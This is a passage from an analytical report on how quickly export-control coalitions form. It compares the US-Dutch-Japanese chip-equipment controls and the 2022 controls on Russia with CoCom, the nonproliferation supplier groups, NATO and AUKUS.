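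The October rules put some pressure on Dutch industry without binding it directly. Swanson reports that the new foreign direct product rules covered chips but not the machines that make them, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling equipment unless their own governments intervened. But Schreinemacher told parliament in the December letter that the rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. In December the Commerce Department also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the most advanced Chinese maker of lithography machines, on its list of restricted buyers. CSIS thinks this probably helped win over the Dutch and Japanese, because the listing made it harder for a Chinese competitor to get the foreign parts needed to build replacements for their machines.

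### An understanding that nobody announced

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, led the final talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. Biden had met the Dutch and Japanese prime ministers separately earlier that month. According to Durbin and Madhani's *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China* (2023), an Associated Press report, a White House spokesman confirmed the talks and said they also covered aid to Ukraine, but declined to say whether there was a deal on chips. Both that report and Swanson's rely on unnamed people for the agreement itself. The date is well supported by press reports, but no government published a text that could confirm it.

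An agreement in principle may have come earlier. On 12 December, 66 days after the American rules rather than 112, the Dutch newspaper *Financieele Dagblad* reported a deal to limit exports of chip technology to China. When two members of parliament asked whether the report was true, ministers replied on 20 December that they could not discuss talks with partners and that no change of policy was at issue at that moment (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)*, 2022). That answer could have been honest even if officials had already agreed on the outline, because policy would not change until the cabinet decided. Still, the January date is better supported, because several news organisations reported it and the Dutch announced a measure within six weeks.

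CSIS's sources confirmed two parts of the understanding: the Dutch and Japanese would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and they would stop their companies from selling China replacements for the American equipment it could no longer buy. Swanson's source said the restrictions covered at least some DUV machines. Nobody published the technical limits, the list of other equipment or any American promises in return. CSIS inferred from the American rules and the 2021 recommendation that the lithography restrictions probably covered EUV and immersion DUV machines, and perhaps components and advice.

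Fear of Chinese retaliation was the main reason for the secrecy, according to a person quoted in press reports cited by Mayer Brown. Both countries had companies with large sales in China, and the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands publicly warned of consequences. Rutte said only that the Dutch government communicated about the subject "in a very limited way". Even ASML said it knew no details. Members of the Dutch parliament could read a confidential annex to the December letter and attend closed briefings. British members of parliament seem to have had less access when CoCom began meeting.

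### From the understanding to rules in force

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government announced its controls in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). Schreinemacher wrote that the Netherlands would require licences for very specific technologies, including the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment. She mentioned talks with international partners but no agreement with the United States. The government would propose the same controls to the Wassenaar members but expected little from this because Russia could block them, so it would set up a national list in the meantime.

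The legal route was fairly short, although ASML had expected that parliament would need to pass new laws. CSIS thought ministers might rely on an article about weapons of mass destruction in an EU regulation, and suggested that the United States stressed nuclear weapons in its own rules partly to remind the Dutch of that article. The government instead used another article of the regulation, which lets member states control extra goods for reasons of public security, and issued the rule as a ministerial order. Schreinemacher signed it on 23 June, and the Staatscourant, the official gazette, published it on 30 June as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It took effect on 1 September. The interval met the minimum notice that Dutch practice requires and would give companies time to adapt, as the minister explained in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government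 publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

Japan announced its measure later than the Netherlands but brought it into force sooner. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry released a draft on 31 March, according to Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang's *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It issued the final documents on 23 May and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Japan also acted under existing law, amending an ordinance under its 1949 foreign exchange and trade act.

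| Step | Date | Days since the reported DUV request | Days since the US controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported US request on DUV machines | 1 June 2022 | 0 | – |
| US equipment controls in force | 7 October 2022 | 128 | 0 |
| Understanding in Washington | 27 January 2023 | 240 | 112 |
| Dutch letter to parliament | 8 March 2023 | 280 | 152 |
| Japanese draft rule | 31 March 2023 | 303 | 175 |
| Japanese final rule issued | 23 May 2023 | 356 | 228 |
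| Dutch rule published | 30 June 2023 | 394 | 266 |
| Japanese rule in force | 23 July 2023 | 417 | 289 |
| Dutch rule in force | 1 September 2023 | 457 | 329 |
| Dutch controls fully effective, by one account | January 2024 | about 580 | about 450 |

Japan and the Netherlands took 112 days to reach the understanding and another 217 to turn it into rules. CoCom's founders, by contrast, took 22 months from the start of American licensing to reach agreement, but only four more to approve common lists. About two months of the delay in 2023 came from the notice each government gave between publishing its final rule and enforcing it, which was 61 days in Japan and 63 in the Netherlands. The United States gave no such notice, though it allowed goods already in transit to be delivered until 7 November. Chinese buyers had time to stock up while Japan and the Netherlands wrote their rules.

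The last date in the table is the least certain. The gazette and the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) both say the Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023, but Fortune reported in April 2024 that they took effect in January 2024. The most likely explanation is that licences issued for 2023 deliveries let ASML keep shipping some of the listed machines until the end of the year. If so, the licence requirement began in September but did not fully affect deliveries until about four months later. The January date is the better one for measuring when China stopped receiving the machines.

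### How the three sets of rules differed

The American rules name China, while the Dutch rule requires a licence for exports to any destination outside the EU. A member of parliament asked Schreinemacher why the March letter had not mentioned China. The answer was that Dutch export control policy is neutral between countries and that officials would look at the product, the user and the destination each time (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, 2023). Japan's rule also covers all destinations, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Exports to China need individual permits (Jiji Press, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭*, 2023).

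The three governments fit the definition of a denial coalition, although only the United States named China in its regulations. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) notes that the Japanese change followed talks with the Americans and Dutch about further restricting exports to China. British officials had similarly planned to avoid naming their target in 1949.

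The three countries differ more in how officials judge licence applications. American officials start from a presumption of denial for Chinese companies. Japan would not, according to a July 2023 Reuters report cited by CSIS. The Dutch government promised to judge each case on its merits, although a legal commentary on the March letter, published on JD Supra, predicted that it would refuse licences for China. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government publishes a general rule for refusals, so the texts alone don't show whether their controls amount to a ban.

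Japan's list is also longer than the Dutch one. Its 23 items cover cleaning, deposition, annealing (heating a wafer to repair or alter its layers), lithography, etching and testing. The Dutch list includes three kinds of deposition equipment, the thin protective films used in EUV machines, equipment for making those films, and lithography machines. Dutch officials expected only 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. The numbers are small because few companies make such equipment and a single machine can cost tens of millions of euros.

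The Dutch limit on lithography shows how precisely a government can draw a line between models. It covers all machines that use light shorter than 193 nanometres, which means EUV. It covers the others only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller and can also line up a new pattern on an earlier one to within 1.50 nanometres. The Wassenaar list has the same 45-nanometre limit, but uses a k₁ of 0.35 in the Rayleigh formula, while the Dutch rule uses 0.25. For an immersion machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the results are:

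Wassenaar list: 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres, so no licence is needed.

Dutch rule: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres, so the machine is within the limit.

A DUV machine without the layer of water, with a numerical aperture of about 0.93, has a resolution of 52 nanometres under the Dutch rule's formula and so remains uncontrolled. The alignment condition also exempts older immersion machines. Good alignment is especially useful for multiple patterning, because each pattern has to fit between the earlier ones.

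In practice, ASML needed licences for its NXT:2000i and later models, according to van Gerven's *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. This was narrower than the 2021 American recommendation and what CSIS had expected from the understanding, both of which covered immersion machines in general. Either the Americans had settled for less in January or the Dutch wrote a narrower rule than the Americans wanted. Van Gerven cites a Reuters report that Washington was not satisfied. This makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, though a government can also accept a compromise and keep asking for more. The Dutch widened the rule in September 2024.

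The American rules also depend on what a factory makes, and the allied ones mostly do not. An American company needs a licence to sell even a general-purpose tool to a Chinese factory making 14-nanometre chips. A Dutch or Japanese company could sell the same factory anything not on its government's list. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, described this kind of gap to the Senate in February 2023, before either partner had published a rule. He predicted that the allies would not restrict particular Chinese companies as the Americans did, and would have no special controls on supplies for China's own equipment makers. Two years later, CSIS compared the rules and found that the allied controls were weaker in these ways.

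Wolf's remaining example was servicing. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so withdrawing engineers can hurt a factory that already has all the machines it needs. Americans need a licence to service equipment in an advanced Chinese factory, no matter who made the equipment. CSIS found no comparable control on Dutch or Japanese citizens, because their governments do not treat work on advanced chips as support for weapons of mass destruction.

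Schreinemacher told parliament in April 2023 that Dutch staff would always be involved in setting up the machines, and that this required export licences. The Dutch list includes software and technical knowledge for the listed machines. But some servicing of machines sold earlier continued, since American officials were still urging the Dutch to end it in April 2024, according to Fortune.

### Two starting dates

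| End of the count | From the US controls of 7 October 2022 | From the first EUV talks, late 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, 27 January 2023 | 112 days (under 4 months) | 49–52 months |
| First partner rule in force, 23 July 2023 | 289 days (9½ months) | 55–58 months |
| Both partner rules in force, 1 September 2023 | 329 days (11 months) | 56–59 months |

The ranges in the last column assume that the first talks took place between October and December 2018. The American campaign may have begun earlier that year, which could add as much as nine months to these times.

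Counting from October 2022 measures how long the United States had to act alone. For 112 days it had no assurance that the Netherlands and Japan would follow, and for 329 days American companies were giving up sales while at least one of the two had no new rule in force. This count is useful to an official deciding whether to impose a control before allies agree. It is a poor measure of how long it took to persuade the allies, because much of the persuasion happened before October 2022.

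Counting from 2018 measures the time from a first request about one machine to a broader set of controls in three countries. This count fits the Netherlands better than Japan, which has no known part in the EUV dispute. It also includes long stretches in which Washington may not have been asking for anything new, since the Dutch had met the original request by the summer of 2019. The reported DUV request of June 2022 is probably a better starting point for the broader controls, but that date depends on a conversation that the Dutch minister would not describe.

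Whether the chip coalition formed faster than CoCom depends on the starting point. CoCom reached political agreement 22 months after the lead state imposed its own controls, and the chip coalition did so in less than four. Measured from the first request, CoCom took 17 months, if Washington's August 1948 order to open talks counts as the request. The chip coalition took about eight months if the first request came in June 2022, but around 50 if it came in late 2018.

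## How fast have other denial coalitions formed?

CoCom and the chip-equipment coalition are too few cases to show whether denial coalitions usually form quickly or slowly. A third coalition, against Russia, formed much faster than either. When the United States imposed technology controls on Russia on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 32 other governments had already committed to similar rules. Three older groups, which try to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and missile technology, took between 15 months and more than four years to form.

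### Planning before the invasion

In October 2021, a group of US officials alarmed by intelligence about a Russian military build-up around Ukraine began work on a package of sanctions, CNN's Mattingly reported. By mid-November, the White House and the Treasury, State and Commerce departments were working on it intensively. The Americans therefore had at least a month before the end of the year to decide what they wanted, and about four months before they needed the sanctions.

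The date they first asked their allies for export controls is less clear. The G7 foreign ministers publicly threatened Russia with "massive consequences" on 12 December 2021, so the allies had discussed sanctions of some kind by then. Detailed talks on technology took place in February. Days before the invasion, President Biden sent a team of trade and finance specialists to Brussels, and meetings there and in Paris, London and Berlin often ran for six hours, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2022).

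Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, went on that trip. She recalled in *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) that a deputy then spent another week in Brussels settling the remaining differences, while officials negotiated remotely with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Agreement took less than a month, counted from these meetings.

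That count leaves out earlier groundwork. The United States had tightened its controls on Russia after the occupation of Crimea in 2014, and its allies had imposed restrictions of their own. In September 2021 the United States and the EU also set up a working group on export controls, which put the right officials in regular contact, although it was not specifically about Russia. In 2022 the United States and its allies were therefore expanding existing arrangements, whereas CoCom's founders had to start almost from nothing.

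### Who had rules in force, and when

The American rule took effect on the day of the invasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required a licence to send Russia any listed item in seven broad categories, from electronics and computers to ships and aircraft. Officials were to refuse almost all applications. The rule also named the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as committed to "substantially similar" controls, though some had not yet put theirs into effect.

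The EU adopted its regulation on 25 February and brought it into force the next day. British controls followed on 1 March and Japanese ones on 18 March. South Korea, which the Americans had left off the original list, joined it on 4 March and applied its own new controls from 26 March. On 30 March Kendler said that all 33 partners had adopted the American policy of refusing licences.

| Step | Date | Days since the US controls |
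|---|---|---|
| US officials begin work on sanctions | October 2021 | 4–5 months before |
| Talks in Brussels, Paris, London and Berlin | February 2022 | Up to 3 weeks before |
| US controls in force, with 32 governments committed | 24 February 2022 | 0 |
| EU controls in force | 26 February 2022 | 2 |
| British controls in force | 1 March 2022 | 5 |
| South Korea added to the US list of partners | 4 March 2022 | 8 |
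| Japanese controls in force | 18 March 2022 | 22 |
| South Korea's new controls in force | 26 March 2022 | 30 |
| All 33 partners' controls in force, according to Kendler | By 30 March 2022 | 34 at most |
| Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland added | 8 April 2022 | 43 |

The last four additions brought the coalition to 37 partners, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland to Global Export* (2022). Switzerland, which had stayed out of CoCom because it was neutral, joined this coalition in six weeks. Some researchers also count Taiwan and Singapore, which restricted exports to Russia but were not among the 37.

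Partners saved time by copying a US list of less sensitive items, such as some aircraft parts and electronics, that the United States had controlled without its allies. Kendler said that the partners adopted the 52 categories of these items Washington had chosen for Russia, and the EU just renamed them. CoCom's members, by contrast, had argued over individual items for more than a year.

The resulting rules were similar but not identical. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-collected data on the bans of 35 countries, covering about 6,000 detailed product codes, and finds that the lists varied substantially between countries. Governments also differed over which Russian companies to name, and some used financial sanctions where the United States used export controls. The 34 days in the table are the time it took to put broadly comparable controls in place. Agreement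 on a single embargo list, which CoCom had by May 1950, would have taken longer.

### How the exemption worked

The American rule included two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology. One covered listed items sent anywhere in Russia. The other covered almost everything made with listed American technology, except food and medicine, if it was going to the Russian military or its suppliers. The United States had never applied such a rule to an entire country. The bureau expected it to produce 2,000 extra licence applications a year, compared with 350 from the new controls on listed American goods. On 2 March it extended the controls to Belarus to stop Russia from obtaining the goods there, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Russia and Belarus Rule Fact Sheet* explains.

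Companies in the listed partner countries were exempt from these two rules because their own governments would be controlling the same exports. Under the exemption, some of the less sensitive American parts in goods shipped from those countries also no longer counted towards the threshold for American content in foreign goods. The United States had tried to use that threshold against ASML's EUV machine.

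A government outside the coalition therefore could not keep its firms entirely free to sell to Russia. It could leave them subject to American licensing, or adopt similar controls and issue the licences itself. South Korea faced this choice. On 3 March its trade ministry reported that Washington wanted stricter Korean controls before it would grant an exemption, according to Lee, in *Ministry of Industry Discloses US Commerce Department's Position*. Consumer goods such as smartphones, cars and washing machines could go to Russia with or without the exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security granted the exemption on 4 March.

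Kendler presented the arrangement more gently, as a response to companies' complaints about American rules reaching into Europe. Both accounts can be true. The threat of US licensing probably hurried South Korea, but it explains less about the EU, which faced a war on its border and had its own rules in force within two days. American officials also needed the Europeans, because the United States supplied only about 5 per cent of Russia's imports, while the whole coalition supplied about half.

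The exemption also produced a dated public list of members, which makes it easier to measure how fast the coalition formed. Neither CoCom nor the chip coalition had such a list.

### What Russia could still buy

Kendler told the same audience that the value of American exports of the newly controlled items to Russia had fallen by 99 per cent from a year earlier. A better test of the controls is what Russia managed to buy from all countries. Much of the evidence concerns the common high-priority list, which covers 50 types of goods that the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan consider most important to Russian weapons production. These include chips, radio equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

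Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics, so researchers at the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, add up what other countries report selling to it. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell to well under half their earlier average immediately after the invasion, but began to recover by late 2022, less than a year later, as Chinese sales grew. In the tracker's next edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) put China's share at 75–85 per cent, up from 25–30 per cent before the war. The total value of these imports had still not returned to its pre-war level by late 2025, when the data end.

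These figures miss some trade. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of the goods in 2023, reports no product-level statistics, and other countries report late or have reasons to hide their sales. The institute found noticeably more trade in leaked or purchased Russian customs records than in its own totals, so the recovery was probably stronger than the tracker shows.

Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records up to December 2023 to compare how imports from each country changed after the invasion for products that country had banned and products it had not. Imports of banned products from the countries that had banned them fell 55 per cent relative to the rest. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose nearly 150 per cent. Across all suppliers, imports of sanctioned products were down 27 per cent, so Russia had replaced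 about half of what it lost.

The records also give each shipment's country of origin. Almost all the growth in sales from friendly countries was in goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it came originally from the sanctioning countries. This was mostly smuggling or resale, with only a little backfilling by Chinese and Turkish manufacturers. The tracker's chip data are consistent with this, since Hong Kong, a resale centre, became Russia's largest chip supplier.

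*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a French study, was much less favourable to the controls. It compared import volumes in 2021 and 2023 and found that extra purchases from non-sanctioning countries had fully replaced lost imports for 73 per cent of high-priority products, but only 37 per cent of all sanctioned products. It also found that total imports of sanctioned goods had risen after the invasion while other imports had fallen, which seems to contradict the 27 per cent decline.

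The studies differ mainly in what they compare. Russia's war industry wanted far more electronics and machinery after the invasion, so imports could rise and still be well below what it would have bought freely. Egorov and colleagues try to remove this extra demand by comparing sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones in the same broad category, so their estimate is the better guide to what the controls achieved. Emlinger and Lefebvre come closer to showing what Russia actually received, but they count every product equally in their 73 per cent figure, so a minor component matters as much as an advanced chip. Weight and quantity are also poor measures of quality, and Emlinger and Lefebvre found signs that the new suppliers sold inferior goods.

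The effect of the controls varied greatly by product. Before the war, Russia bought most of its highest-priority chips from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Those purchases jumped to $63 million in December 2021, two months before the controls, apparently because Russia was trying to stockpile. Afterwards, even Hong Kong sold Russia fewer of these chips each month, by value, than the Netherlands had. Bearings and optical parts were easier to replace, with help from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and imports of them probably declined little. Imports of computer-controlled machine tools and their components rose above the pre-war level, although Russia had previously bought the great majority from coalition countries.

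Sales from a single new supplier could also surge and collapse within months. In an average month of 2023 India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods. Monthly sales reached $137 million by August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to a July letter in which a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks that they might face sanctions for handling such sales. The timing fits, though sales kept climbing for a month after the letter.

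China was harder to deter. In the first half of 2025 it reported selling Russia $1.9 billion of high-priority goods, only about 7 per cent less than a year earlier, according to SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre on Eastern Europe.

### What Russia paid

Estimates of how much more Russia paid for these goods range from under 50 per cent to about 300 per cent. *From Sanctions to Price Surges* (2025), by the Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola, compares prices for sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion, then looks separately at China and Turkey. Chinese prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by an average of 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). The value of trade can therefore rise even when the quantity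 falls. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia, for example, grew by 76 per cent in value while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, as Fortune (2025) reported from the same research, so each unit cost about twice as much (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02).

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | Chinese prices to Russia for controlled goods, 2024 against 2021 | 87% higher |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Prices to Russia for high-priority goods after the invasion, allowing for changes in prices to other countries | 122% higher |
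| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Chinese prices to Russia against Chinese prices to other customers, high-priority goods, 2025 | About 300% higher |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | All suppliers' prices to Russia against world prices, high-priority goods, most of the war | Less than 50% higher |

The last two results come from the same dataset. A premium of 300 per cent means that Russia pays China four times what China's other customers pay, which is a good sign of how weak Russia's bargaining position has become. But other suppliers charge Russia a much smaller premium, and even give it a discount on some radio equipment. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to the overall extra cost of the goods, and it appears to have declined in recent months. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better or more specialised models, so the controls can't account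 for all of the 300 per cent.

Emlinger and Lefebvre found that transport and insurance for high-priority goods from non-sanctioning countries became 53 per cent more expensive relative to the goods' price. They attribute most of the general rise in import prices to exporters who took larger profits once their Western competitors had left.

Higher prices and missing parts did some damage. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue compared with similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent. The losses lasted through 2022 and 2023. But Russia continued to get Western parts, which Ukrainian authorities regularly find in its weapons. The coalition was complete in about five weeks and suppliers were working around it within a year, but four years later it was still making the goods scarcer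 and more expensive.

### Three supplier groups

Governments have also formed groups of suppliers to control the spread of particular weapons. These groups coordinate export controls much as denial coalitions do, but they do not strictly count as such because, like the Wassenaar Arrangement, they name no rival state. Each began in response to a recognisable problem.

India tested a nuclear explosive on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, met secretly in London in April 1975 (November in some accounts) to discuss common rules for nuclear exports. In January 1976, 20 months after the test, they exchanged letters accepting a set of guidelines, which was the beginning of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By September 1977 the group had 15 members, who agreed on an expanded text that the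 International Atomic Energy Agency published in February 1978. The guidelines covered specifically nuclear goods, and the group did not add a list of dual-use goods until 1992.

The Australia Group coordinates export controls against chemical weapons and, since the early 1990s, biological ones. In March 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran in its war with Iraq. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade, and several governments responded by requiring licences to export such chemicals. Their lists differed, so buyers could look for the country with the weakest rules. Australia proposed a meeting to bring the lists into line. Fifteen countries and the European Commission attended it in Brussels in June 1985, 15 months after the UN report. As with CoCom, some members had controls before the group existed.

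The Missile Technology Control Regime had no single trigger. American officials had become worried about rocket work in several countries, including South Korea's missile test in 1978 and India's first satellite launch in 1980, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can be adapted to carry a warhead. President Reagan issued a directive in November 1982 ordering a policy on the subject, and talks with the other G7 governments began the following year. The seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987, about 53 months after the directive. It restricted rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and the technology to build them. By some accounts the members were already applying draft guidelines in 1985, which would shorten the formation time by up to two years.

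### Comparing the times

The table shows how many months each coalition took to reach two milestones. The first is political agreement, meaning the first joint commitment or, for the Australia Group, the first meeting. The second, in the last column, is when all the original partners had rules in force or, where no such date exists, when they agreed on a common list or text.

| Case | Counted from | Months to political agreement | Months to partner rules or common text |
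|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on Russia | US controls, February 2022 | 0 | 1 |
| Controls on Russia | Start of US planning, October 2021 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
| Chip equipment | US controls, October 2022 | 4 | 11 |
| Chip equipment | Reported DUV request, June 2022 | 8 | 15 |
| Chip equipment | First EUV talks, late 2018 | 49–52 | 56–59 |
| Australia Group | UN report, March 1984 | 15 | – |
| CoCom | US licensing, March 1948 | 22 | 26 |
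| CoCom | Order to open talks, August 1948 | 17 | 21 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Indian test, May 1974 | 20 | 40 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | First meeting, April 1975 | 9 | 29 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | US directive, November 1982 | – | 53 |

The controls on Russia are the fastest even when measured from the first American planning. The zero in the first row overstates their speed, though, because officials expected the invasion and negotiated beforehand. Nobody had prepared nuclear export rules in anticipation of India's test, so measuring both cases from the events that triggered them exaggerates the difference between them.

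The order of the slower cases is less certain. The chip coalition ranks from second to nearly last depending on its starting date, and the nuclear group reached political agreement faster than CoCom if its count begins with the first meeting. But apart from Russia, no case in the table took less than a year to go from a first request or trigger to working rules or a common text.

These times look shorter than they should because all these cases eventually formed a group. Failed attempts are left out because they have no formation time. One such attempt began in December 1981, when the United States responded to martial law in Poland by stopping its companies from selling equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Six months later it extended the ban to foreign firms using American technology. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts,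 and Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, after almost a year of trying without gaining a coalition.

A list of successes drawn up a few days before the understanding in Washington would also have left out the chip coalition. Bown notes that the administration that had 37 partners against Russia acted alone against China in October 2022. Requests that allies turned down in private are even harder to find, so nobody can say how many attempts failed alongside the six that succeeded.

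The result also depends on which partners the table counts. It treats the Russia coalition as complete once the governments that wanted to join had rules in force. China, which already supplied more than a quarter of Russia's high-priority imports before the war, was never one of them. If a complete coalition must include every major supplier, the one against Russia still has not formed.

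## Do denial coalitions form faster than military alliances?

The agreement to create CoCom took nearly twice as long to reach as the North Atlantic Treaty, although the US government began work on both in the same week of March 1948. Twelve governments signed the treaty about 12 months after the first secret talks. The CoCom agreement came 22 months after the US Cabinet decided to seek allied export controls.

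Formation times were closer in a more recent pair of cases. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment about eight months after the first reported request to restrict DUV machines. Australia, Britain and the United States took about six months to agree on AUKUS, their 2021 pact to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. But the chip coalition turned its agreement into rules much faster than the AUKUS governments turned theirs into a plan.

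### Two negotiations that began in the same week

Britain had asked for American protection before March. In December 1947 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the US secretary of state, George Marshall, that Western Europe needed some form of union backed by the United States. In January Bevin privately asked what the Americans might do, probably in the British ambassador's letter of 13 January 1948, which is listed in the State Department's collection of diplomatic papers *United States encouragement of a Western European Union*. Marshall replied that the Europeans should first show what they would do for each other, and on 17 March Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty in Brussels.

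Five days later, according to an essay on the history website Bunk, American, British and Canadian officials began secret talks at the Pentagon. Sayle's *Enduring Alliance* (2019), a history of NATO, notes that they had not settled the form of a security system or its membership. Theodore Achilles, one of the American negotiators, recalled that the talks lasted about two weeks and ended in a secret agreement that there would be a treaty. He was speaking in a 1972 interview published by ADST, which collects the recollections of American diplomats. The Cabinet made its decision on export controls on 26 March, while the talks were still under way.

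| Date | North Atlantic Treaty | CoCom |
|---|---|---|
| March 1948 | Pentagon talks begin (22 March) | Cabinet decides to seek parallel controls (26 March) |
| June 1948 | US Senate endorses regional defence pacts (11 June) | – |
| July 1948 | Talks with Canada and the Brussels Treaty governments open (6 July) | – |
| August 1948 | Working group meets daily | Order to open talks in Europe (27 August) |
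| September 1948 | Negotiators complete a joint paper (9 September) | Separate talks with each government |
| January 1949 | Treaty talks continue | Europeans meet without the United States |
| April 1949 | Twelve governments sign (4 April) | British licensing begins |
| August 1949 | Treaty in force (24 August) | Technical talks with France and the Netherlands |
| October–November 1949 | – | Consultative Group formed, then made permanent |
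| January–February 1950 | – | Agreement to create CoCom, then its first meeting |
| May 1950 | – | Common lists approved |

All the governments in the July 1948 treaty talks had joined CoCom by early 1950, so the difference in speed can't be due to different partners. It doesn't depend much on the choice of starting date either. The treaty was signed 15 months after the British letter of 13 January, and CoCom was agreed 17 months after the August order to open talks. CoCom was faster only if those starting dates are used and the informal creation of the Consultative Group in October 1949 counts as the agreement, and then by about a month.

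The treaty would probably have come sooner without American politics. Achilles recalled that the administration did not dare move until the Senate had passed a resolution supporting such pacts. The resolution passed by 64 votes to 6, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That vote came a little over two months after the Pentagon talks ended. The negotiators had a paper on the treaty by 9 September, now published as *Washington Exploratory Conversations on Security* (1948), but then waited for the November presidential election, according to CEPA's *The Odd Couple*. They resumed in December. The two pauses account for about five of the 12 months.

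### Why the treaty came first

European governments were asking for the treaty, but the request for controls came from Washington. After signing the Brussels Treaty, the British and French foreign ministers pressed the Americans to respond quickly. The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Need for a Transatlantic Partnership* quotes Jack Hickerson, Achilles's superior, as saying that the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia that February had "scared the living bejesus out of everybody in Western Europe". Fear of the Soviet Union made governments want American protection, but it also made some of them reluctant to provoke Moscow with an embargo.

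The two agreements also burdened their members at different times. A defence promise is a burden mainly if war comes, though American senators did worry about paying to arm the allies. Export controls cut companies' sales from the first day, and in 1948 Western Europe could hardly spare its trade with the east.

A treaty is also easier to word than an embargo. As Poast and Dancy explain in *Alliance treaties* (2026), treaty texts can specify the terms of military cooperation and still leave members considerable flexibility. Hickerson wanted language that a milkman in Omaha could understand. The negotiators based the central article, on responding to an attack, on the text of the Rio Treaty, a recent defence pact between American states. They did argue for weeks about how long the treaty should last. France wanted 50 years and the Americans thought the Senate would accept no more than 10,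 so the final text allows members to leave after 20. Officials discussing an embargo had to settle well over a hundred such questions, and flexible wording could not settle whether a machine tool needed a licence.

The treaty also had more people working on it full time. Hickerson and Achilles spent about a year and a half on little else. From July to September 1948 their working group met every working day. When instructions from a capital made agreement impossible, its members worked out a better text and then tried to get the instructions changed. Export controls had no such group until late 1949. According to the US Commerce Department, even in 1955 most CoCom members supplied little technical help and kept no permanent delegation in Paris comparable to the American one.

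### AUKUS and the chip controls

New alliances have become too rare to provide a modern comparison. Kinne (2020), in *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)*, points out that the world's alliances have changed little for decades, while governments sign a growing number of narrower defence agreements. AUKUS belongs with these narrower agreements because its members were already allies and it contains no new promise to fight. Its main project is to build at least eight nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines for Australia, and it also covers cyber, artificial intelligence and quantum technology.

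Australia first approached Britain about the AUKUS pact in March 2021, according to the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, in Shephard Media's *DSEI 2021* (2021). The head of Australian intelligence, Andrew Shearer, attended a meeting in Washington on 30 April, according to Solidarity's *New details on how Australia pushed the US for nuclear subs*, an article based on a book by the journalist Andrew Fowler. The leaders of Australia, Britain and the United States announced the pact on 15 September and gave themselves 18 months to find the best way to deliver the submarines. Security & Defence PLUS's *AUKUS Briefing Book* (2023) gives the deadline as 15 March 2023. The joint steering groups first met almost three months after the announcement, on 9 and 14 December, according to the UK government's *Readout of AUKUS Joint Steering Group Meetings* (2021). The governments announced their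 plan on schedule in March 2023.

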